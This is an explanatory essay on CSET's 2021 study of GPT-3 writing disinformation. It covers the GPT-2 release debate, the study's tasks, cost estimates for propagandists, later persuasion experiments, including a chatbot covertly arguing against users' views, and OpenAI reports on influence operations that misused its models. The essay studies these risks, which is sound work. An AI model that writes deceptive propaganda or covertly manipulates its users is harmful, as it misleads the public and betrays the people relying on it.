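# CSET's "Truth, Lies, and Automation" (2021) and the debate over restricting access to language models

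## Why was access to GPT-2 and GPT-3 restricted before the report?

*Truth, Lies, and Automation* is a study of whether a computer program can write disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova published it in May 2021 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute. They tested GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had unveiled a year earlier, on six writing tasks typical of disinformation campaigns. At the time, only people approved by OpenAI could use GPT-3. The reasons for this restriction go back to a dispute in 2019 over whether OpenAI should publish GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2.

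### Prompts, fine-tuning and weights

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue or answer the text a person gives them. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, solely to predict the next word from all the words before it. To write a passage, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. The text a person supplies at the start, called the prompt, steers the topic, style and slant of what follows. A headline tends to produce a news story, and a few tweets tend to produce more tweets in the same tone. The CSET researchers called the technology "autocomplete on steroids" in Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021).

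The early models' output was uneven. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. It sometimes described fires burning under water. Such failures hinder a propagandist less than the average quality would suggest, because a propagandist can ask for several drafts and keep the best one.

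Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts, so that it writes in a particular style or does a particular task. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that a user could request a review by star rating and product category. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing than the original training. Lohn told Breaking Defense that the CSET team needed half an hour of fine-tuning to get a passable imitation of The New York Times.

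Training a language model produces a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, which is 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2 and 175 billion for GPT-3. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and fine-tune it. The developer cannot monitor what they do or take the copies back. If users instead get access through an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on the owner's computers, and users send prompts over the internet and receive text in return. The owner can then screen applicants, monitor their use and cut them off.

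### The campaign the authors had in mind

*Truth, Lies, and Automation* uses a campaign that people wrote by hand as its point of comparison. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg, led Russia's effort to sow discord on social media around the 2016 US presidential election, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019). This was an influence operation, a covert or deceptive effort to change the opinions of a target audience, and it took a lot of labor. Prosecutors alleged that the company had hundreds of employees, some inventing fictitious people and others giving technical support, with separate departments for graphics, search-engine optimization and finance, according to the Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*.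 They also alleged that more than 80 employees were working on the project aimed at Americans in July 2016. KQED, a California broadcaster, reported from the same indictment that the monthly budget passed $1.25 million by that September. Staff worked in day and night shifts and timed their posts to American time zones, according to Fortune (2018).

The operation also produced a large amount of content. *Russia and The Mueller Report*, a summary of the special counsel's findings, gives an estimate of 80,000 pieces, which as many as 126 million people may have seen. The number of people reached is little evidence of how many were persuaded, and the indictment did not allege that the operation changed the election's outcome.

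A language model could take over only part of this work, because people would still have to rent servers, steal or invent identities and keep hundreds of accounts active. But writers were a substantial part of the payroll. "Truth, Lies, and Automation" describes a possible future campaign in which managers instruct a machine and pick its best results instead of overseeing teams of writers, according to a passage quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). OpenAI had been worrying about something similar since early 2019.

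### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the company first gave the number as 117 million). It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It feared the larger versions could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, and produce abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

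In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing smaller versions first and larger ones later so that people had time to study each before the next. It released the 355-million-parameter version that month, arguing that the risk was well below that of the full model and that many other groups could already train something comparable. It also began sharing the two larger versions privately with researchers. The 774-million-parameter version followed in August. By then OpenAI had four research partners with access to the full model. Cornell University studied how readily people believed its text, a center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. In November OpenAI published the full 1.5-billion-parameter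 model, including its weights.

In an early experiment by OpenAI's partners Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from The New York Times. A person had selected some of the samples, as a disinformation team would, so the 72 percent reflects human selection as well as the model's output. OpenAI wrote in August that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version anyway, after seeing useful applications such as code completion and no attempts at malicious use.

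For the final step, Cornell compared the model sizes by asking respondents to score the credibility of each model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI called the full model's 0.19-point lead over the 774-million version marginal.

OpenAI said that this small gain made it more inclined to publish. Anyone who wanted to write fake news with GPT-2 had been able to use the 774-million-parameter version for free since August, and OpenAI could not take it back. The November release could therefore add only the harm of going from 6.72 to 6.91. It also had a definite benefit, because researchers who wanted to detect the full model's text could now work with the model itself.

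The argument is sound as far as it goes, but in any staged release each step looks small next to the one before, even as the steps add up. From 355 million parameters to 1.5 billion, the score rose by 0.84, and most of that rise came with the August release, which OpenAI made before it had these numbers. The score also measures only how believable a text seems, and a propagandist would care about other things, such as how many drafts it takes to get a usable one.

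Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got models that could produce synthetic propaganda for each. GPT-2 could therefore be misused, but OpenAI said it had so far found no strong evidence that anyone was doing so. The company had seen some discussion of spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual cases, and it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

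Detection was only a limited safeguard. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9 percent or better. Such high accuracy matters because a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

### Was it worth doing?

CSET observed in a review of 2019 that machine-learning researchers mostly disliked the policy, while people in AI governance mostly liked it. The researchers were defending their field's norm of sharing advances so that others can check and extend them.

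The argument for delay starts from the fact that a developer can always publish later but can never unpublish, an asymmetry the law professor Rebecca Crootof described in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). She also warned against taking it too far, because a strict rule of caution would block a great deal of useful work. Delay also gave the partners months for study. Solaiman and colleagues' *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account of the episode, says the stages were meant to allow time between releases to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

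Others reproduced GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. OpenAI had said from the start that this was possible, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done it. No full-size copy was public when OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version that month. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* records that two master's students released one before the month ended. One was Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the staged release was not particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

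The best reply to Huyen is the case of Connor Leahy, an independent researcher who announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. After talking with the company and others, he kept it private. He also acknowledged that his copy performed significantly worse than the original, so replication was harder than it looked. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also withheld the large version of Grover, a similar model, at first, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a version as large as those already public. But this kind of restraint spreads by persuasion, and one unpersuaded group is enough to end it, as happened here after about six months.

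Critics also complained that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academics were calling the model nothing special and the secrecy a way to get media attention. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, which produced alarming headlines on the same day. Some critics suggested the name "ClosedAI." Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intent but questioned the fanfare.

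Crootof accepted that a company could use safety as a pretext for secrecy. She proposed that developers disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge the reasons. OpenAI had done much of this. It is hard to tell from what followed whether the danger was overstated. The absence of known misuse in November fits the critics' view, but it would also be expected if the smaller models were too weak for propagandists to bother with, or if someone had misused them without being noticed.

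The most substantive complaint was about outside research. Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because similar models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. In the magazine The Gradient, Hugh Zhang of Stanford made a broader case for releasing the model. According to Dynamically Typed's *Should OpenAI open-source their impressive new language model?*, he argued that an open release would teach the public what such systems could do, while secrecy would leave the technology to states and large organizations. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied to Zhang by rejecting the assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

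OpenAI responded by sharing the model with its partners and publishing about 250,000 samples of output from each version for anyone who wanted to study detection. This helped, but the partners were only four institutions, a small part of the research field. In November, OpenAI nearly conceded Cohen's point when it gave detection as a reason for releasing the weights.

Staged release stayed in use after GPT-2. Solaiman (2023) found in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that some researchers still recommended it, and gave an example of how it can fail. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

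### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in stages, but in June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API, in a private beta that people had to apply to join. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. First, selling access would pay for its research. Second, the models were so large that few organizations could have run them. Third, misuse would be easier to deal with, because the company could widen access gradually and withdraw it from anyone who did harm, whereas it could not take back published weights.

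Restricting access to GPT-3 served both OpenAI's commercial interests and its safety aims, which is the situation Crootof's pretext problem describes. In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. Outsiders could no longer tell from the company's conduct which motive was behind the restrictions, though the commercial benefit did not make the argument about misuse false.

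Customers who wanted to launch an application built on GPT-3 first had to pass a review. OpenAI asked who the users would be, how risky the application was and what the customer planned to do about misuse. The reviewers were most wary of open-ended tools that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. OpenAI said it would end access for harassment, intentional deception, radicalization, spam or astroturfing, which means passing off an organized campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021 but kept the review of applications, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

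Academics could apply for access through a separate route. By September 2020 tens of thousands had applied, but OpenAI was admitting very few and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. It gave the CSET team free access to GPT-3 to study disinformation. A propagandist in 2021 would have had to deceive OpenAI's reviewers or find another model. Buchanan and his colleagues thought that governments such as China's and Russia's could almost certainly train and run a similar system themselves.

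## What did the report test, and what did GPT-3 manage to do?

The CSET team had access to GPT-3 for six months, Lohn told the Black Hat security conference in August 2021, according to Threatpost. The team gave it six writing tasks, all of them forms of "one-to-many" disinformation, in which an operator spreads messages to a wide audience, as Global Government Forum's *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn* (2021) explained. The study did not cover conversations with individual targets.

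The researchers treated GPT-3 as half of what they called a human-machine team. A person wrote the prompt, GPT-3 generated text, and the person selected or edited the results, often changing the prompt and trying again. The person's share of the work and the quality of the evidence both varied a lot from task to task. The researchers surveyed more than a thousand readers only for the last task, persuasion, and based several of their other conclusions mainly on their own reading of the output.

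### Tweets and news stories

Narrative reiteration means producing many short messages that push one theme. The researchers gave GPT-3 a set of tweets denying climate change, and it wrote similar ones, including an attack on the activist Greta Thunberg. CSET concluded that GPT-3 "excels with little human involvement" at this task. The model needed very few examples. Breaking Defense reported that when the team gave it five tweets from CSET's own account, it continued in the institute's style.

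GPT-3 is well suited to writing tweets because they are short. Musser told SC Media that the model still tended to drift off topic in long passages, but that hardly matters to someone who wants to flood Twitter. It also helps that a climate-denial tweet doesn't have to be true. The assessment covers how the tweets read, however, and the researchers did not measure whether these tweets changed anyone's mind about the climate.

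In narrative elaboration, a more demanding task, the model gets a prompt as short as a headline and has to write a medium-length story that fits a chosen worldview. The researchers took headlines from The New York Times, from The Epoch Times, which strongly opposes China's Communist Party, and from Global Times, which the party controls. GPT-3 had to write each article in the style of the paper that the headline came from. CSET graded the results with its own classifier, a program that judges which paper an article resembles. The articles meant to resemble The New York Times matched its style only 52 percent of the time, according to an interview with Lohn on CSET's website. If the classifier was choosing among the three papers, random guessing would have scored about 33 percent, so GPT-3 could imitate the style to some extent, but not reliably.

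The researchers then fine-tuned the much smaller GPT-2 to imitate the newspaper, and the scores rose significantly. For this task, a little extra training helped more than using a much larger model.

It is less clear how much a good score on this test shows. An article can score well by using the words and subjects a newspaper uses most, even if it makes no sense. Lohn cautioned that the distinction between the newspapers came from CSET's own classifier. His interviewer noticed that the paragraphs tended to stop connecting after the first few, which a careful reader would find odd.

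GPT-3's results were more consistent with extremely slanted headlines than with neutral ones, and the authors called extremism "a more effective way of controlling the machine." A neutral headline leaves the story's slant open, so the slant may change from one attempt to the next.

Editing also helped. In a story about the June 2020 protests at Lafayette Park, beside the White House, GPT-3 referred to "Mayor Trump." The researchers checked the story for such mistakes and passed it around the office, where most of their colleagues had trouble telling whether a person had written it. The test was informal, and because the article had been corrected, the result is evidence about GPT-3 and its editors together. Lohn was also unsure how many propagandists would want long articles.

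Narrative manipulation means rewriting a real news story to suit a chosen slant. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2021), the researchers had GPT-3 rewrite five Associated Press articles about events not covered in its training data, giving them a strongly positive or strongly negative slant. *Disinformation at Scale*, Lohn and Musser's slides for Black Hat, gives an example from January 6, 2021. The original article reported that President Trump had not asked his supporters to disperse after they stormed the Capitol. In GPT-3's version, he was saddened by the chaos and wanted them to be peaceful.

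Georgetown students then judged whether the stories were authentic. Of 20 rewrites, 11 convinced at least one student, according to Threatpost. This is a weak test, because the more students read a rewrite, the more likely it is that at least one will believe it. If ten students read each rewrite and each had an 8 percent chance of believing it, about 11 of the 20 would convince at least one. The more useful finding is that the rewrites scored lower for authenticity than the real articles did. CSET called the study small and concluded only that GPT-3 did "reasonably well" with little oversight.

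Lohn's interviewer also complained that the rewrites were often vague new stories on a similar theme and used little of the original's information. That would matter to a propagandist, who twists a real report to borrow the credibility of its facts.

### Conspiracy theories and divisive messages

The researchers tested narrative seeding, which means devising new stories that could grow into conspiracy theories, by having GPT-3 imitate QAnon posts. QAnon is an American conspiracy theory built on cryptic posts by "Q," an anonymous author who posed as a government insider. Given a short instruction and some sample posts, GPT-3 wrote more posts like them. It also named Huma Abedin, an aide to Hillary Clinton, whom the researchers had not mentioned. Musser took this as a sign of how well the model had learned who the theory's villains were.

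GPT-3 matched QAnon's style closely, partly because the model's usual faults matter less in that style. In a passage quoted by Vice, the authors observed that QAnon's vague and sometimes nonsensical style fits what GPT-3 writes when it has trouble staying consistent. They also observed that false statements are not a problem because QAnon already contains many.

The researchers could not ethically test the posts on QAnon's followers, which they called "a significant limitation," so nobody knows whether believers would have taken the posts seriously. Seeding is also supposed to mean coming up with something new, but GPT-3 was continuing a theory with established characters and catchphrases, which presumably appeared often in its training data. CSET thought GPT-3 could likely do the same for other conspiracy theories. That is a reasonable guess about existing theories, but a weaker one about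 a theory nobody has thought of yet. CSET's answer was that GPT-3 can produce so many stories that the odds of one going viral may rise. The size of any increase depends on the chance that a single story catches on, which the study had no way to estimate.

Narrative wedging means aiming messages at members of a group, often a racial or religious one, to deepen divisions or provoke action. One example was meant to discourage Christians from voting. This task took more human work, with a researcher revising the prompts until the model produced usable messages for each group. CSET reported that a human-machine team could craft credible ones "in just minutes." GPT-3 also used stereotypes and racist language, including slurs, which CSET singled out as a concern.

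The researchers themselves again judged the messages credible. The messages were designed to prompt action, but no one in the study took any, so Vice went well beyond the evidence when it wrote that the team had found GPT-3 could help turn online activity into real-world action. An offensive message also isn't necessarily effective. An operator pretending to belong to the group would have to discard many of the messages containing slurs, so human selection probably matters a lot for this task.

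### The persuasion survey

The researchers tested persuasion with a survey rather than relying on their own judgment. It covered two foreign-policy questions, whether the United States should withdraw its remaining troops from Afghanistan and whether it should impose sanctions on China. GPT-3 wrote short statements for and against each policy, some tailored to the reader's political leanings, and people chose which ones to use. Respondents read a handful of statements, rated how convincing they were and gave their own position on the policy. The researchers then compared the respondents' answers with those of a control group.

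The samples in the Black Hat slides are ordinary political arguments. One case for leaving Afghanistan was about the cost of the war, and one case against sanctions was that they would make China less willing to cooperate on climate change. A newspaper columnist could have written either in good faith. The survey therefore tested whether GPT-3 can argue, and it is only indirect evidence of whether GPT-3 can deceive. It is still relevant because real influence operations use many sincere-sounding arguments from fake people, but lies might be more or less persuasive than these arguments.

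Infosecurity Magazine reported around 1,700 participants, while *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (Dunhill, 2021) reported 1,171. The smaller number might cover only part of the sample, such as the people who saw GPT-3's messages, but neither account explains the difference.

Dunhill reported that respondents found the statements at least somewhat convincing 63 percent of the time, and 70 percent of the time when the statement agreed with their existing view. "At least somewhat convincing" is a low bar, and people tend to like arguments for their own side. Whether anyone changed their position matters more.

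CSET reported that the share of people opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages from GPT-3. But when the authors discussed the study at a public event later in 2021, Breaking Defense reported that people who read arguments against sanctions were 50 percent more likely to oppose them than the control group. The two figures cannot describe the same comparison. If 20 percent of the control group had opposed sanctions, doubling would raise the share to 40 percent, while a 50 percent increase would raise it only to 30.

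The two figures may differ because "doubled" compares people's answers before and after reading, while the later figure compares readers with the control group. One figure might instead be for a subgroup, or one might be a mistake. Dunhill says respondents became 54 percent more likely to agree with a stance on another issue, which he does not name, and a speaker or reporter could have rounded that number and attached it to China. CSET's summary and Breaking Defense both give the ratio without the percentages behind it, so the discrepancy is unresolved. Without the percentages, the size of the shift is also unknown. A rise from 10 to 20 percent and a rise from 30 to 60 percent are both doublings, but the first moves one person in ten and the second moves three.

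Even the smaller figure is a large effect for a few short messages, but it is much harder to say what caused it. The survey included no messages written by people, and Lohn and Musser told SC Media that they could not yet say whether GPT-3 was as convincing as a human writer, or whether any tweet making any argument would have had the same effect. The second possibility is more serious. Few Americans have a settled opinion about sanctions on China, and someone who has just read five arguments against sanctions and none in favor may temporarily lean against them, regardless of who wrote the arguments.

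Musser drew a worrying conclusion from this at Black Hat. If weak arguments work when there are enough of them, he said, GPT-3 might not need to be particularly good. That follows, but if almost any argument will do, a propagandist could also use a mediocre human writer or recycle old posts, and GPT-3's only advantage would be volume. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* later provided part of the missing comparison. In its experiment, 24.4 percent of people who read nothing agreed with the propaganda's thesis, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read real propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's.

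Human selection also makes the result harder to interpret. Respondents saw only statements that people had picked, so the survey shows what the team could do at its best, and an average GPT-3 statement would presumably have done worse. Separating GPT-3's contribution from that of the people choosing requires a study with both selected and unselected messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* tested unselected AI messages alongside human-written ones and AI messages that people had chosen from a batch.

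The researchers asked people for their opinions soon after the reading, and Musser acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about how long the effects would last. For ethical reasons, they did not run a live campaign. The survey seems more likely to overstate what GPT-3 could do than to understate it, because people taking a survey read what is put in front of them, while on social media they would skip most of it and run into replies from the other side. Dunhill suggested that the survey might understate GPT-3's abilities, because people scrolling through social media would respond differently. The two issues in the survey also do not usually inflame partisan feeling, and opinions on abortion or gun control would probably be harder to shift.

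### The press dispute of May 2021

The study came out on May 19, 2021, and within days headlines claimed that GPT-3 could "dupe" readers. The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) objected on May 25, calling the research strong but the coverage exaggerated. Its main argument was that GPT-3 worked only for tweet-sized text, and even then people had to do a lot of sorting to find usable output. It argued that this made the model useless to troll farms, which already know their best talking points and mostly need to repeat them from as many accounts as possible. It added that a person can make up a plausible falsehood more cheaply than GPT-3, or copy what is already popular on a radical forum.

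The Next Web was partly wrong even in 2021. It described GPT-3 as a generator of gibberish that was at least as likely to produce nonsense as an answer, but the model had needed little help to write the climate tweets. It also dismissed the articles as pretty much useless, although fine-tuning had made the news stories more consistent and an edited one had puzzled CSET's own staff. But it was right about the headlines. The study's strongest evidence came from messages that people had chosen, and a headline about GPT-3 duping readers doesn't mention those people.

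"Truth, Lies, and Automation" imagined a future campaign with human managers who picked the machine's best results, and this kind of selection was part of the method it tested. Musser later said that the best results in practice came from quick rounds of feedback between a person and the model, although people tend to imagine models writing entirely on their own. Buchanan also saw a use that The Next Web had overlooked. GPT-3 lets operators try many variants of a message and see "what sticks," he told Axios, so even a troll farm with good talking points could find out which wording of them works best.

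The report called its results "a low-end estimate" of what systems like GPT-3 could offer. The researchers had worked under ethical constraints, and an adversary without those constraints and with more money and technical skill could likely get more out of the model. This is convincing for the quality and quantity of text, and the gain from fine-tuning a much smaller model supports it. It is less convincing for the persuasion survey, because a captive reader and hand-picked messages could have made the effect larger than it would be in a real campaign. CSET also conceded that it was hard to know whether adversaries would choose to use such systems.

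Comparing the time a person spends getting each usable message from GPT-3 with the time it takes to write one from scratch would settle the argument with The Next Web. A troll farm would have no use for GPT-3 if sorting its output took longer than writing the messages by hand. CSET's "just minutes" for the divisive messages suggests that sorting was quick, but it doesn't show how many drafts the researchers threw away or how long a practiced writer would have needed.

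## How useful is a human-machine team to a propagandist?

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Musser calculated how often a language model's drafts must be usable for it to save a propagandist money. His central estimate was about one in four.

The calculation assumes roughly CSET's loop, in which an operator prompts the model for a batch of drafts, keeps the usable ones and revises the prompt if there are too few. A good prompt can be reused for every later batch, so even the divisive messages, which took more human work than the tweets, could require little work per message in bulk.

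A model can be useful in this loop even if it can't replace a writer, as long as the operator can sort its drafts quickly enough. Suppose an operator can write a post in four minutes and check a draft in 40 seconds. If three in four drafts are usable, each usable post takes about 53 seconds of checking. If only one in ten is usable, each takes nearly seven minutes, and writing the posts by hand is faster.

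### Musser's cost condition

Musser put this in terms of money and added the cost of running the model. The team is cheaper than a writer when

(w/(aL) + IC)/p < w/L

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, so a human-written post costs w/L. The factor a is how many times faster a person can prompt for and check a draft than write a post, so the labor cost of one draft is w/(aL). IC is the computing cost of that draft. The share of drafts that are usable is p, so a usable post takes 1/p drafts on average, and its cost is the total cost of one draft divided by p.

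Musser gave a range for each quantity except p, and this example uses the midpoints. At $5.47 an hour and 15 posts an hour, a human-written post costs about $0.36. If a is 6 and computing costs $0.01, each draft costs about $0.07, so the team breaks even when p is about 0.19, or roughly one usable draft in five. At p = 0.75, a usable post costs about $0.09, a saving of nearly three quarters. With a perfect model, a post would still cost about $0.07, because someone has to read every draft.

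The estimate of one in four (0.25) is an average over 10,000 random draws from his ranges, with a 95 percent interval from 0.12 to 0.51. It is higher than 0.19 mainly because slow checking raises the threshold more than fast checking lowers it. For example, at least half the drafts must be usable when a is 2, and at least a tenth when a is 10.

Most of the uncertainty comes from a. Musser had no study of propagandists to take it from, so he based his range on studies of programmers using code-completion tools. His figures for wages and writing speeds came from a few press reports and job ads about Russian operations. One operation in 2022 offered as little as $1.41 an hour and expected 20 to 25 comments an hour, while an older one expected only five or six tweets. At the lowest wage and fastest writing speed, a human-written post costs about $0.06, so computing costs matter much more and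 the break-even point rises to about a third. The estimates also date from 2023, when the models and their prices were different.

Savings of a few cents per post add up only at large volumes. For a campaign of 10 million tweets with p at 0.75, Musser expected a saving of about $3 million, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some governments work at that scale. He estimated from Twitter's public data that, for each of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, linked accounts had posted a total of more than 10 million tweets by the end of 2021.

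The Internet Research Agency's campaign around the 2016 election was much smaller. At Musser's midpoints, its estimated 80,000 pieces of content would have cost about $29,000 to write, and a human-machine team would have saved about $22,000 of that. The agency's monthly budget passed $1.25 million. The comparison is rough, since many of those posts must have taken longer than four minutes to write and the budget paid for other work, but it suggests that the price of a post may matter little to a campaign. Musser cautioned that maintaining fake accounts can cost more than writing for them.

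His model also leaves out the quality of the text. Copied text and clumsy translations have often exposed influence operations, and language models make fewer of these mistakes. For an operator who writes poor English, that could matter more than the time saved.

### Comparison with real propaganda

Cheaper posts are less useful to a propagandist if they persuade fewer people, and CSET's survey included no human-written messages for comparison. Josh Goldstein and four colleagues made that comparison in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six English-language articles from covert campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran, on subjects such as sanctions and the war in Syria. For each subject, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the original article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three articles.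 Then they asked 8,221 Americans how much they agreed with the articles' main claims.

Reading the real articles raised agreement by 23 points compared with reading nothing on the subject, and reading GPT-3's raised it by 19. The researchers discarded GPT-3 articles only if they were too long or too short, so the 19-point increase is close to what the model could achieve without an editor.

They also had people edit the prompts and select among the outputs. GPT-3's articles were then, on average, at least as persuasive as the real ones, closing a gap of about four points. This may not have taken much labor, since Musser noted that only two of the 18 articles missed the intended claim. That puts p, the share of usable outputs, at 0.89, although he called this a low standard for "usable," and an article takes longer to check than a tweet.

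As in CSET's survey, participants had to read the text, which probably made the effects larger than they would be in a real campaign. This matters less for the comparison between GPT-3 and human propagandists, because it applied equally to both.

### Persuasion by newer models

Later experiments tested conversations with much stronger models than GPT-3. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked Americans to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers told a version without safeguards to argue for the theory, belief rose by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale. When they told it to argue against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points, so having the evidence on its side gave the model no clear advantage. A second conversation, which a propagandist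 would not provide, corrected the false claims and brought belief below where it had started.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared recent models with skilled human persuaders. In conversations about British policy, the models moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The models were also more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

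Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. A model held to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

In a human-machine team, a person who approves every reply slows the conversation down and may make the model much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues restricted speed and length together, so the effect of delay alone is unknown. But a propagandist has a reason to drop the reviewer in live conversations that doesn't apply to posts prepared in advance.

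Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

All these participants had agreed to hear an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert persuasion with open persuasion. For eight weeks, one group of their 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

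Attention is the most likely explanation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. An experiment with an open conversation ensures that people receive the message. In Hackenburg's first experiment, people typically spent 14 minutes on one issue with a persuader who could answer their objections. A covert chatbot can try to persuade its user only when the user raises the subject. A reader may give a post from a fake account a second or two, or scroll past it, and the account usually has no chance to answer the reader's doubts.

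Back-and-forth with a reader may matter less than getting them to read an argument at all. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that interactive or personally tailored messages persuaded people much more than a single generic one. CSET's survey and Goldstein's experiment gave participants complete messages, so they are better evidence of whether a message persuades people who read it than of whether a propagandist can get people to read it.

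Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla concluded that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for most propagandists. But the covert chatbot in their study is more like a popular chatbot controlled by a company or government than like a troll farm. They also did not test the effect of seeing the same claim from hundreds of fake accounts.

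### What exposed campaigns did with the models

Reaching an audience has been the hard part in practice too. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the operations the company had stopped gained no significant audience from using its services. According to Michigan Public (2024), Ben Nimmo, the company's investigator, said that all of them had mixed AI-generated material with other content. He said the models helped with volume and translation, but distribution remained the main challenge.

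Two years later, two groups of accounts that likely originated in China followed a similar pattern. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the first group posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centers for higher electricity bills. The second produced batches of comments and cartoons criticizing American tariffs and technology policy. Both also used ChatGPT for work reports, and the first asked it for code to automate logins. The second campaign's posts mostly drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI rated that campaign Category One, the lowest level of the Breakout Scale, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes as a six-level measure of an operation's reach.

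CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI is not neutral on data centers, since it wants to build them. That would give it a reason to exaggerate the first campaign, yet it found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully. But OpenAI also has an obvious interest in finding that its models helped propagandists little.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported on a Russian operation in Latin America that spread much further, although the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Generating fake material was a minority of the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators also ran a fake research center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that much of what the center published was original research by local employees, who apparently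 did not know they were working for Russians.

In one scheme, the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events featuring a divisive figure from Ukrainian history. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on the figure's supporters in response. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, its first at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Peruvian scheme depended on a convincing impersonation and a subject sure to anger people, and forgers could manage both long before language models existed.

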